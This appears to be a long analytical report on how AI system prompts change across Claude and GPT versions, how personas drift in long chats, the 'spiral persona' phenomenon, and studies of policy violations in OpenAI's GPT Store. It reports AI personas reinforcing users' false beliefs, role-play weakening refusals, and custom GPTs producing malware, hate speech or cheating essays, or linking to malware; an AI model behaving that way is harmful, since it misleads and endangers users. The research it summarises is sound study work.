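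Comparing the prompts of different models can help show whether an instruction corrects one model or applies to all of them. On October 30, Opus 5's prompt included a section on doses of children's medicines that had not been there in July. By November 9, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), the page for an earlier-generation model, included the same section. This looks more like a policy for all models than a correction of one, although both models could have made the same mistakes. Opus 5's October prompt also has a new instruction to write plainly and avoid mannered devices, such as asides between dashes and the phrase "worth noting". Opus 4.7's prompt lacks that instruction, as we would expect if Opus 5 had a writing problem of its own.

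Dates can be misleading too. Four days before the US midterm elections of November 3, Opus 5's published prompt had detailed rules on treating politicians evenly. But its instructions on helping people decide how to vote first appeared in the November 9 version, six days after the election.

### Instructions that disappear and return

If an instruction corrected a habit, its removal might mean the developer has fixed the habit through training. The prompt for Claude 3.7, from February 2025, included two instructions that Anthropic dropped for Claude 4 in May. The first was to number each letter or word when asked to count them, and the second was to quote every condition of a classic puzzle before answering, in case the user had changed something.

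Willison tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 could count letters without the counting instruction in Anthropic's system prompt. It correctly counted the Rs in "strawberry" both in the Claude app and through the API, where that prompt doesn't apply. This suggests the model no longer needed the instruction for this word. But models were famous for getting "strawberry" wrong, so the answer may have been in the training data. A test with less familiar words would be more convincing.

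The puzzle was an altered version of a riddle in which a surgeon can't operate on a boy because the boy is the surgeon's son. In the original, the surgeon is the boy's mother. In the altered version, the surgeon is "emphatically male" and the text states that he is the boy's father, so there is nothing to solve. Claude Sonnet 4 answered that the boy must have two fathers. When Willison put the old puzzle instruction back, the model still answered wrong and needed several more hints.

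Anthropic had therefore removed an instruction while at least one example of the problem remained. It may have dropped the line because it didn't work well enough. A single riddle can't show how the model did on altered puzzles in general, but it does show that an instruction's removal doesn't always mean the problem was fixed.

In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) found that Anthropic had removed a statement that Donald Trump was the current president. Opus 4.6 needed the statement because its training data ended too early, and the newer data for 4.7 made it unnecessary. Anthropic also dropped instructions against describing actions between asterisks and against using the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Willison presumed that the new model no longer had these habits.

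The ban on words did not stay away for long:

| Claude model | Date of published prompt in 2026 | Words to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February 5 | genuinely, honestly, straightforward |
| Opus 4.7 | April 16 | no ban |
| Opus 4.8 | May 28 | genuinely, honestly, actually |
| Fable 5 | June 9 | no ban |
| Opus 5 | July 24 | genuinely, honestly, straightforward |
| Fable 5.1 | September 1 | genuinely, honestly, straightforward |

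If Anthropic had trained the habit out of Claude by April, it would have had no obvious reason to restore the ban six weeks later. Perhaps Opus 4.7 was less prone to the habit than the models just before and after it. Its prompt still had no ban in November, after at least two revisions, which fits that explanation, but Anthropic may also pay less attention to an older model's style. Counting the banned words in many answers from each model, with no system prompt, would show which models had the habit.

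Comparing only two versions of a prompt can also mislead readers about where a line came from. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, calls the ban a "hot fix", a quick repair for a problem that was hard to train out of Fable 5.1 or was reported too late. But Opus 5's July prompt already had the same two sentences, including the explanation that such words sound disingenuous. Anthropic probably copied them into the September prompt, which leaves open whether Fable 5.1 overused the words.

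Developers also remove instructions for reasons unrelated to a particular habit of the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* reports that the company shortened its coding tool's prompt because its newest models work better with fewer rules and examples. Breunig found an example in an extracted prompt for Fable 5.1, where Anthropic had replaced a paragraph on how many searches to run for each kind of question with one sentence telling Claude to run as many as it needs. Breunig suggests that Claude may have followed the old numbers too literally.

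Another deletion is harder to explain. In the Fable 5 prompt, Anthropic told Claude not to encourage users to rely on it or keep talking to it, but it removed that paragraph from the Fable 5.1 prompt. Breunig suggests that the paragraph may have made Claude end conversations too abruptly or reduced how much people used the product, and would like to see the data behind the decision. Anthropic kept an instruction to respect a user's wish to stop talking.

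Sometimes an instruction that disappears from a published prompt has only moved to an unpublished one. The Fable 5 prompt let Claude end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning, and the published prompt for Fable 5.1 doesn't mention this tool. But when Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, the answer included detailed rules for using the tool and attributed them to an unpublished part of the model's instructions. A model can invent such an account, but this one is plausible because Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, used in some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use unpublished versions.

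### Removing one instruction

Breunig also argues that the strict limit on bullet points in Fable 5's prompt partly explains why Fable 5 and Opus 5 wrote in short, curt points squeezed into dense paragraphs. This is plausible, since a model that tends to write lists might drop the bullets but keep the style. But Breunig found the same fault in Opus 5, whose published prompt had a much looser rule from its first day in July. Training seems at least as likely a cause, unless the unpublished versions of the prompt were stricter.

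Ablation can test a claim like this. A researcher runs the same requests with the full prompt and again with one instruction removed, keeping the model, tools and settings the same, and compares the answers. If the dense paragraphs become less common without the rule about bullets, the rule was contributing to them. If nothing changes, the cause is probably something else.

OpenAI's explanation of the goblins included a command that starts Codex without the goblin instructions, so anyone with access could compare the two versions. If the instruction corrects a habit, goblins should become more common without it. They could also become less common, because naming something in a system prompt can make a model mention it. Willison notes that models tend to talk about what is in their prompts, and he later saw a clear example with the Fable 5.1 prompt. In that prompt, Anthropic illustrates its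 rule on characters with a request for a birthday banner showing a fast blue hedgehog, and a reply that offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison sent Claude the same request, it offered him the axolotl too.

The number of runs matters. Suppose GPT-5.5 mentions a creature in 2% of its replies without the instruction. Someone who tries 50 requests has a 36% chance of seeing no creatures (0.98⁵⁰), and might conclude that the instruction does nothing. With 500 requests, they should see about ten.

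Repeated and overlapping instructions also make it hard to isolate the effect of one line. The goblin line appears twice, so deleting only one copy might change nothing. OpenAI's command removes both. The three lines that xAI blamed can be kept or removed in eight combinations, and a researcher might have to test all eight to find out whether one line was enough to do harm or whether they did harm only together.

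Ablation measures what an instruction does, not why somebody wrote it. If Fable 5.1 quoted more lyrics without its new section, we would know that the section works, but not whether Anthropic added it because of the lawsuit. A line that guards against something rare might have no visible effect on ordinary requests and still matter when it is needed. Removing the goblin line could reveal GPT-5.5's habit, but not the Nerdy reward that caused it, which OpenAI needed its training records to find.

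Most products don't let users remove instructions from the system prompt. Testers usually send the same request through the API instead, as Willison did with "strawberry", but this removes the whole system prompt at once and may also change the tools and settings. The API isn't always free of hidden instructions either. In August 2025, Willison found that GPT-5 could give the current date through the API although he hadn't supplied it, which suggests that OpenAI was adding a prompt.

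A researcher can get closer to measuring an instruction's effect by running a published or extracted prompt through the API with and without that line. The result depends on how complete and accurate the copy is. In July 2025, an outsider could have tested Grok using the prompt on GitHub, with and without the sentence about politically incorrect claims, and measured a real difference in its answers, but neither version would have included the lines that xAI later blamed.

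## What shared characters show about persona stability

A persona is the character, tone and role that a model presents, and persona stability is how far these stay the same. A model whose system prompt tells it to speak like a retired sea captain may do it perfectly in the first reply and have stopped by the fortieth. People who write characters for Character.AI or keep a companion in ChatGPT quickly notice when one changes, because they may talk to it every day for months.

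Suppose the captain teaches navigation in short, gruff sentences and never gives an answer before the student has tried. He can be unstable in four ways:

- Over one conversation, he starts out gruff and ends up writing cheerful summaries with bullet points.
- Across repeated runs, he has two daughters in Monday's chat and no children in Tuesday's, with the same prompt.
- Across versions, the company replaces the underlying model and he becomes talkative overnight.
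- Across different models, one company's model plays him well and another's adds a few nautical words to its usual answers.

*LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) distinguishes between stability within a conversation, stability between conversations, and realism. A character can pass a test for one of these and fail a test for another. For example, a captain who makes the same mistake about tides every time is stable but unrealistic.

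### Measuring what is left of a character

The simplest measure of drift over a conversation is the adherence score at turn *t* divided by the score at turn 1. Suppose a researcher lists ten traits from the captain's prompt and counts how many appear in a reply. If nine appear at turn 1 and six at turn 30, the ratio is 6/9, or about 67%.

That figure can overstate the captain's stability. A model without the captain prompt might still show three of the ten traits, since many ordinary replies are short. Subtracting those three from both scores gives (6 − 3)/(9 − 3), so only half of what the prompt added remains.

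*SPASM* (2026) uses a different measure. It asks the character the same questions before and during a conversation, converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, and calculates how far each later answer is from the original. This can detect changes that nobody thought to put on a checklist, but it would also count the captain growing fond of his student as drift.

Asking a character about itself is a poor way to test whether its persona is stable. In *Stable Personas* (2026), seven models played people with different degrees of ADHD. Their answers to a questionnaire about themselves stayed stable, but other models' assessments of the conversations showed the more pronounced symptoms fading over 18 turns. A user who asks a companion whether it is still the same will probably hear that it is, even if its behavior has changed.

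### Why characters fade

Researchers have found evidence for three causes of persona drift: the system prompt's influence weakens as the conversation grows, the model picks up the user's style, and it returns to habits from training.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence for the first two in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave two copies of a chatbot different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French" and an instruction to be very happy, and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. To test a chatbot at a given round, they replaced the message it had just received with a set question and scored the new answer with a short program, such as one that detects French. They averaged the scores over 200 conversations, using random pairs from 100 system prompts. LLaMA2-chat-70B, a Meta model from 2023, followed its own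 prompt less and less and gradually took up the other chatbot's instructions.

Li and colleagues suspected that the drift came from a decline in attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier piece of text when it chooses the next one. In a smaller Llama 2 model, the share of attention going to the system prompt dropped sharply between turns but stayed almost constant within each reply. If added text were simply diluting the prompt's share, it would have fallen steadily with every word. They called the link a hypothesis because they had only seen the decline and the drift occur together. The hypothesis is supported by a test in which a method that forced more attention onto the system prompt balanced stability and performance better than two alternatives.

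The best evidence for returning habits comes from *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assigned eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, to seven newer models and continued each conversation for over 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat. Some conversations consisted of interview questions about the character, and others of real users' requests, such as a plan for four days in Lyon.

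The characters faded in both kinds of conversation, but more when the models had tasks to do. The models' answers to a personality test also moved toward the ones each model gave with no character assigned, a shift that erratic behavior alone would not explain. As the characters faded, the models refused more unsafe requests, which was also closer to their default behavior. None of the conversations came close to the models' context limits, so the character descriptions were still available to them.

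### The assistant axis

A model's default persona can drift too. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, a study involving Anthropic researchers, measured this drift inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions under five prompts for each role. They averaged the model's activations, the numbers it computes while writing, separately for each role and for its normal answers. The assistant axis is the direction from the average across all roles to the average for normal answers.

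Roles such as consultant and reviewer were close to the assistant end, while roles such as ghost and bard were far from it. Pushing the activations away from the assistant end made the models more willing to claim a human name or a birthplace. Pushing them further made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style.

Other AI models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The models being tested stayed near the assistant end when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with all three tested models and all three simulated users.

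The content of a user's message explained 53–77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. A model's position therefore seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on where it was before, although users' messages also reflect the earlier conversation.

Practical requests favored the assistant persona in both studies, so the results are compatible even though Lestat drifted toward that persona and the default assistant drifted away from it. A recipe request resembles what people usually ask an assistant, so it weakens a vampire character and steadies a default chatbot. A conversation about grief or machine consciousness calls for a different kind of speaker. Keeping the conversation about the sea would probably help the sea captain character last.

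Lu and colleagues also tried holding the default persona in place with activation capping, which sets a minimum for how assistant-like the activations can be:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the model's internal state at one layer, *v* is the axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the state's position along it, and *τ* is the minimum position. If *v* has length 1 and *τ* is 5, the formula adds 2*v* to a state at position 3, which moves it to 5, and leaves a state at position 8 unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, the method cut harmful replies to prompts that misuse role play by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall performance on four benchmarks. It needs access to a model's internals, so users of ChatGPT or Character.AI can't apply it. It would also move any character far from the assistant closer to it, including those people want.

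### Tests on current models

Newer models still drift out of character. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. The models played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four models rated the student's latest messages on an 18-item symptom scale with a maximum score of 54. Some simulated students received no help. Others received a two-sentence reminder of their persona or the full description again, either on a fixed schedule or whenever the score had moved too far. A final group received corrections written by another model for the specific behavior that had drifted.

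| Help during the conversation | First score | Last score | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | 28% |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 41% |
| Short reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 40% |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 50% |
| Full description, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 49% |
| Specific correction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 71% |

Intervening only after drift appeared made no clear difference overall. Each message affected only the student's next reply. On the fixed schedule, scores rose by an average of 0.8 points in the stretches just after the model received the full description again and fell by an average of 5.2 points in the other stretches, though those include the steep drop at the start.

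Some of the specific corrections' success may come from how Leins and colleagues measured it. The model writing the corrections could see the student's ratings on each symptom, so the corrections partly prepared the student for the test. The study also has no human comparison. A real student might mention fewer symptoms after half an hour of chatting because they had already talked about them.

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied the default persona in real work, using 57 long sessions that people had donated from the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. To leave the original sessions undisturbed, the researchers copied them at several points and asked each copy questions such as what its favorite programming language was. In a fresh chat, a model might reply that it has no preferences, but after hours of debugging it might name Python. A judge model scored replies from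 0 to 3 for how much they sounded like the usual assistant, and the researchers compared them with replies given after meaningless filler text of the same length.

In the main test, which used one session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real work than after the filler, so text length can't fully explain the drop. The drop appeared early and didn't keep growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped by 0.83 points while Claude Opus 4.1 hardly changed, so the company that made a model doesn't predict how stable it is. In a September extension, Claude Opus 5 dropped by 1.20 points, Claude Fable 5.1 dropped by less, and GPT-6 barely changed.

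These numbers depend heavily on the judge. When Ding and colleagues repeated the scoring with five judges from different model families, the scores differed even on whether the average across the sessions went up or down, though they were consistent on which models changed more. All 23 models in the main test were also continuing a transcript that Claude had written, so most were responding to another model's style. A developer that is happy for its model to have a favorite language wouldn't consider this drift a fault.

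A short reminder brought nearly every model back to its usual style. In a separate test of whether models followed formatting instructions, a similar exchange that didn't mention a persona worked just as well, so the interruption may matter as much as the reminder's content.

### The same character in a new chat

*PICon* (2026) asked characters basic questions about themselves, then asked again in a new session. Character.AI scored 0.55 for consistency, compared with 0.92 for the DeepPersona system and 0.31 for another, Consistent LLM. The paper also tested the last two with the models' randomness turned off and the questions in a different order. DeepPersona's score barely changed, but Consistent LLM's fell to 0.15. Randomness therefore doesn't explain all of the inconsistency, but it's hard to say how much the question order mattered because both conditions changed at once.

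Many Character.AI characters may be inconsistent because their creators wrote so little. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) found that only 33% of the chatbots had a long description, which can hold up to 500 characters, and 4% had a definition, which can hold up to 32,000. More may have hidden definitions, which the study could not count. If the captain's creator never mentions children, the model has to invent an answer each time somebody asks about them. The model also has to supply most of his voice, so a new model is likely to change him more than it would change a character with pages of sample dialogue.

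Most stability studies use characters that researchers wrote or took from fiction. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of companion chatbot safety, instead started with 500 popular characters from Character.AI. It then used GPT-5 to write their backstories and ran them on GPT-4.1, so its results can't show how stable the original characters were on Character.AI's own model.

Personality scores also vary when nothing has happened to the character. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) tested whether events such as a personal loss would change models' answers to a personality questionnaire. GPT-5.5's trait scores moved by an average of 0.123 after an event, but by 0.064 when it just retook the test. Someone who compares one chat from before an update with one from after it could easily mistake this variation for a change in personality.

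### Moving a companion from GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users had built companions on GPT-4o, and they protested until OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers a few days later.

*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025 on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community with more than 27,000 members. ChatGPT came up as a partner's platform in 36.7% of the posts and Character.AI in 2.6%, possibly because Character.AI users have their own forums. About 250 posts were mainly about model updates and loss. Based on the paper's percentages, around 68 of these described a rupture or grief, and around 56 described ways to preserve a companion.

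One technique members had worked out was to ask the companion to describe its own style in detail, save the description as its "voice DNA", and paste it into ChatGPT's custom instructions whenever the voice changed. Members also kept PDFs of important conversations, built custom GPTs, and retold the shared history to the new model. One member advised correcting replies immediately, for instance by saying that an answer was too sterile and should be more emotionally real.

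Leins and colleagues tested similar methods a year later. Pasting in the saved voice repeats the full description, and complaining about a sterile answer is a specific correction, the kind that worked best. These corrections work for as long as they remain in the conversation or in ChatGPT's saved memory. They don't retrain the model on the spot, although the member believed that it learned from enough of them.

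Some members said their companions had carried over to GPT-5, and others said the new model was nothing like the old one. Pataranutaporn and colleagues could collect only top-ranked posts, which can't show how often a transfer worked. The posts also can't show which technique made the difference, because someone who pastes in a description, retells six months of history and corrects every reply has also given the model a lot of their own writing to imitate.

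Members also noticed changes when no new version had come out. One wrote that a companion seemed slightly different after every break. OpenAI may have changed ChatGPT, or the member may have seen normal variation between runs.

OpenAI said in January 2026 that it had restored GPT-4o because some Plus and Pro subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative ideation to other models, and because they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It said this feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now choose a base style such as Friendly and adjust warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1% of OpenAI's very large user base still chose GPT-4o each day, but that figure would understate demand if it included people whose plans didn't offer the model.

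When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it moved existing conversations and custom GPTs to newer models. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in custom GPTs until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. On March 11, OpenAI also removed GPT-5.1, one of the models meant to recover some of the warmth. Users who had moved a companion to GPT-5.1 had to move it again within a few months, and the retirement of custom GPTs means that users who keep a companion in one have to move it again.

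Despite this, researchers have rarely measured what happens to a persona when a model changes. *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025) noted that the question had received little attention. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) identified no earlier study that had tested users' complaints that GPT-4o's successors were cold and robotic. It concluded that empathy had not changed. The users could still be right, because a reply can be as empathetic as before yet sound like a different persona.

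GPT-4o remained in the API after February, so researchers could have tested the techniques fairly. They could have run a member's saved description several times on both GPT-4o and a newer model, then asked the member to pick out the old companion without telling them which model wrote which replies.

### Spiral personas

Other users were spreading characters on purpose. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) describes manually reviewing hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts whose owners believed they had awakened an entity in their chatbot. The entities had a lot in common. They wrote manifestos about their own awareness, used alchemical symbols, and kept returning to recursion, flames and above all spirals. Lopez calls them spiral personas.

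Users shared two kinds of text to create or restore these personas. A "seed" is a short prompt meant to produce a persona of this type in any chat. A "spore" is a longer store of information for restoring one particular persona, much like the saved voices on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced something that felt like this type of persona.

Lopez found almost no cases from before January 2025 and a surge at the start of April, nearly all involving GPT-4o. Activity fell after OpenAI withdrew that model in August. Lopez compares the personas to parasites because they depended on people to spread them and, in most cases, seemed to reinforce their users' false beliefs. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up by another writer, examines what that comparison would predict.

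The similarity may arise because models tend to write this way when a conversation turns to their own nature. Llama 3.3 and Gemma 2, which both came out before the surge, became mystical when Lu and colleagues pushed them far from the assistant persona. A commenter on Lopez's post had collected passages about recursion and the void from even older models, including one that Llama 2 wrote in 2023. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) links drift to models' more general tendency to settle into recurring modes in long conversations. These findings make the mysticism less surprising, but they don't explain why the spiral became the favorite image.

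The users may also have copied each other. They posted seeds across many subreddits, and someone who has read twenty spiral manifestos will bring the vocabulary into their next chat even without a seed. Lopez thinks the themes mostly arose independently, partly because users were upset to find their private insights on other people's pages. But those users may have forgotten where they picked up the ideas, as people often do.

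Copying could also continue through training data, and some of the manifestos had that purpose. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a precedent from another field. In 2024, academics invented an eye condition and posted two obviously bogus papers about it, and chatbots later described it to users as real. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), a small Qwen model trained on texts of this mystical kind wrote about spirals when given an opening about a nonprofit fellowship, which shows that training can instill the style. But as the paper's title indicates, repeating the process mostly changes nothing further, which is evidence against a runaway loop.

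Lopez's selection could also account for some of the resemblance. Lopez was looking for a particular type of persona and was less likely to include one that talked about angels or quantum healing. The timing of the surge is also weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI updated ChatGPT on March 27, April 10 and April 28, and almost any surge that spring would have come close to an update. Lopez favors the March update because it came just before the surge.

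Researchers could separate these explanations by starting new conversations with no saved memory and comparing three openings: a real seed, an equally mystical text that avoids the community's vocabulary, and a plain question about whether the model is aware. They would run each opening many times on models from before and after 2025. People who didn't know which opening or model had produced a transcript would then count the spirals. Spirals after the plain question, even in the older models, would suggest a tendency of the models, while spirals after only the seeds would suggest copying. If, as another commenter suggested, a seed carries little information and only triggers something already in the model, the mystical text should work about as well as the seed.

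A few hundred conversations might still be too few to detect a rare tendency. Lopez estimates that people started about 15.8 billion chats with GPT-4o between April and early August 2025. If one in ten million of those had produced a spiral persona with no outside influence, there would have been about 1,580 cases, enough to fill the forums, but a few hundred laboratory conversations would almost certainly have produced none. Detecting a tendency that rare would take either simulated users who talk about consciousness for weeks, as the real users did, or a search of OpenAI's own logs.

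Researchers could also use the logs to test how much Lopez's selection mattered. They could draw a random sample of long conversations in which users said their chatbot had awakened, whether or not those users ever posted about it, and count all the themes. If spirals were no more common than angels, the resemblance would be mostly a result of where Lopez looked. If spirals were common even among people who had never visited the forums, neither selection nor direct copying could explain them.

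## Comparing store policies with what assistants do

Many shared characters and prompts come with no standard to judge them by, but an assistant in a store has to follow the store's written rules. A policy gap is a mismatch between those rules and what the platform's assistants do or what it allows to stay listed. Suppose a store bans assistants that help students cheat, and a teacher finds one that writes a complete history essay on request. There are four possible gaps, and each needs different evidence:

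- No rule covers the case. The store may ban cheating in exams and not mention essays. To show this, the teacher needs a copy of the policy that applied on the day of the test.
- The rule is vague. A ban on "academic dishonesty" may or may not cover an essay that a student could use as a model. If several people apply the rule separately to the same replies and often disagree, it is too vague to settle those cases.
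- The store doesn't enforce the rule on its listings. An assistant called Essay Cheater obviously breaks the ban. If it is still listed weeks after somebody reported it, the problem is enforcement.
- The underlying model breaks the rule. If the plain model writes the same essay in response to the same request, the builder's instructions probably aren't the cause.

An assistant can have several of these problems at once. If the store deleted Essay Cheater, students could still get essays from any other assistant that runs on the same model.

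### Judging the listings

OpenAI used automated checks, human reviewers and user reports to keep forbidden assistants out of the GPT Store. *A report exposes policy violations in OpenAI's GPT Store* nevertheless describes the store's moderation as very light, citing a TechCrunch survey in which many listings seemed to break the rules. A reporter's list of examples can't show how common violations are, so researchers tried to check the whole store.

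For *GPTRACKER* (2025), Shen, Shen and colleagues searched the store every two weeks for each of the 10,000 most common English words. Between March and October 2024, they collected 755,297 GPTs. They used GPT-4o mini to check each one's name, description and conversation starters against 11 kinds of forbidden use, which flagged 3,166 GPTs. Two researchers then read those listings and counted a GPT as misused only if both agreed. That left 2,051 GPTs from 1,634 builders, or 0.27% of those collected.

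The largest groups were illegal activity (710), fraud (544) and economic harm (338). Some of these labels sound worse than what they cover. The fraud group includes many tools for getting AI-written text past AI detectors, and the economic harm group includes many sports-betting helpers.

Shen and colleagues left out legal, financial and health advice because OpenAI's guidelines on those subjects had become unclear, so the 0.27% covers only rules they thought they could apply. Their 11 categories also omit romantic companionship, which OpenAI bans.

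The true share of rule-breaking listings is probably higher. In a sample the researchers labeled by hand, the model's cutoff caught 83% of the misused GPTs. That sample included no GPTs with scores in the bottom half of the scale, so more misused ones may have gone unnoticed there. Requiring both readers to agree affects the share less, since counting all 3,166 flagged GPTs would raise it only to 0.42%. Shen and colleagues also mention that Su's group had read 1,000 listings by hand and found eight misused ones. If those 1,000 were a random sample, the true share would probably be between 0.35% and 1.6%.

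Very few of the 2,051 listings had a large audience. The full set had about 740,000 conversations, an average of 361 per listing, and a single tool for evading AI detectors accounted for roughly 300,000 of them. Removing that tool would have reduced use as much as removing about 1,400 of the others.

OpenAI's response suggests that most of these were enforcement failures. The researchers reported 1,804 GPTs on September 11, 2024. OpenAI acknowledged the report, and by September 25, 1,316 of them (73%) were gone, the largest wave of removals in the data. Many had been in the store for months. OpenAI may have disagreed about some of the remaining 488 or not yet reached them, and more disappeared over the following weeks. The researchers reported another 247 in November and were still waiting for an answer when they submitted the paper.

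Five builders made new versions of GPTs that had disappeared, in one case within days and under almost the same name. The researchers could spot this only when the builder used the same account, so the real number may be higher.

An assistant that advertises forbidden behavior doesn't always deliver it. Shen and colleagues sent the builders' own conversation starters to the 1,314 misused GPTs that had any. Among assistants that used no tools, the malware group answered 84% of the time and the hate speech group 46%. A listing still breaks the rules even if the assistant refuses, but a count of such listings overstates how much forbidden material people can get from them.

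According to the paper's abstract, assistants connected to outside services answered more often. In the illegal activity group, they answered every time, while assistants without tools answered 77% of the time. However, only 49 of the 4,579 test conversations used an outside service alone, and these were spread over several groups. In the economic harm group, the connected assistants answered less often than the others, mainly because their connections failed.

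### Harm that the listing doesn't mention

A builder with something to hide can write a harmless description. To look for such cases, Shen and colleagues checked the 26,275 web domains that appeared in GPT listings, using a service that combines the verdicts of more than 90 security companies. They counted a domain as malicious if at least four companies did, and found 50, connected to 446 GPTs. One builder had made 80 assistants for everyday tasks such as designing logos, all of which displayed a link to a suspected malware site. People had used these assistants 139,435 times, though nobody knows how many clicked the link.

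Asking these assistants questions might not reveal a dangerous link, because an assistant that designs logos can do its job well even when one is present. Shen and colleagues recommended that OpenAI scan the links and any pages they redirect to.

The problem persisted two years later. *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a custom GPT called "Plus 5.6" that the security company Huntress discovered. It posed as an official OpenAI model and sent people to an outside page that tricked them into installing malware. Since the GPT was on the real ChatGPT site, the usual advice to check the web address wouldn't have helped.

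### Asking the assistants

Other researchers have tested how assistants respond to users. *Unsafe by Design*, for example, tests 14,904 custom GPTs for seven kinds of security weakness. The most detailed comparison of assistants' behavior with OpenAI's rules comes from a team led by the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid.

For *Towards Safer Chatbots* (2025), Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues searched the GPT Store with words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework", and collected 782 GPTs in three categories: romantic, cybersecurity and academic. GPT-4o read each GPT's title and description and wrote five direct requests that might lead that GPT to break the relevant rule. The researchers sent the GPT these requests, and GPT-4o judged the replies. The researchers counted a GPT as non-compliant if even one reply broke the rule.

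By that standard, 459 of the 782 GPTs (58.7%) broke the rules. The share was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones. One of the most popular academic GPTs wrote a complete university essay, though its builder advertised it only for searching and summarizing documents. Popularity was almost unrelated to compliance, so a user couldn't have avoided the problem by choosing a well-known assistant.

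The judge had an F1 score of 0.975. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged replies that are violations, with recall, the share of violations that the judge flags. The score comes from 40 replies labeled by one person. The judge's accuracy was 97.5%, so it got one reply wrong. With so few replies, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 87% to nearly 100%.

When a single bad reply is enough to fail an assistant, small judging errors add up. If the judge wrongly flagged 2.5% of acceptable replies, an assistant that always followed the rules would still have a 12% chance of failing a five-request test. That is higher than the 7.4% failure rate among cybersecurity GPTs, so judging errors could account for much of that figure, but they fall far short of explaining a 98% failure rate.

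Rodriguez and colleagues had also planned to use indirect requests, such as ones framed as fiction. Three of them separately labeled the same replies and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Their agreement was 0.826 for replies to direct requests but only 0.126 for replies to indirect ones, so they left indirect requests out of the main test. A builder reading OpenAI's one-sentence version of a rule has little chance of knowing whether a story breaks it, given that three people who had written detailed criteria together couldn't agree.

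Those criteria also affect the results. OpenAI's rule is "We don't allow GPTs dedicated to fostering romantic companionship." The researchers turned this into a list of forbidden behaviors that includes any romantic role play. But they also searched for the word "relationship", which would find assistants that give advice to couples. If one of those played along with a single request to act as a girlfriend, it would fail the test even though it isn't dedicated to romance. OpenAI's rule on academic dishonesty is about misuse, and an assistant's reply doesn't show whether the person will hand in the essay it wrote. The researchers acknowledge that the final interpretation of the rules belongs to OpenAI.

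### Why 0.27% and 58.7% can both be right

The two figures are more than 200 times apart, but they measure different things. GPTracker's 0.27% is the share of listings across the store that openly advertised something forbidden. The Madrid figure is the share of GPTs, from three categories chosen because OpenAI has rules about them, that gave at least one reply that broke those rules when asked for one. An assistant that has an innocent description but writes essays on request would count only toward the Madrid figure. The two studies also checked different rules, and GPTracker had no category for romance, where the Madrid team found the most violations.

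The number of requests also matters. If an assistant breaks a rule with probability *p* each time somebody tests it, and the tests are independent, its chance of at least one violation in *k* tests is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each request had a 10% chance of getting a reply that broke policy, testing each assistant with eight requests would flag 57% of them, even though 90% of replies were fine. Five requests each, the number the Madrid team used, would flag 41%, and a single request would flag 10%.

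The table applies the formula in reverse to find the rate per request that would produce each of the Madrid results if every GPT in a category were equally likely to break the rule. It also shows how many GPTs would then fail a longer test.

| Category | Failed with 5 requests | Rate per request | Would fail with 20 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic | 98.0% | 54% | nearly 100% |
| Academic | about 67% | 20% | 99% |
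| Cybersecurity | 7.4% | 1.5% | 26% |

Real assistants differ in how likely they are to break a rule. Perhaps two-thirds of the academic GPTs write every essay requested and the rest never do. In that case, 67% of the assistants would fail however many requests the researchers sent, and the rate per reply would also be 67% rather than 20%. Readers could distinguish these situations if the researchers published the share of violating replies alongside the share of violating assistants.

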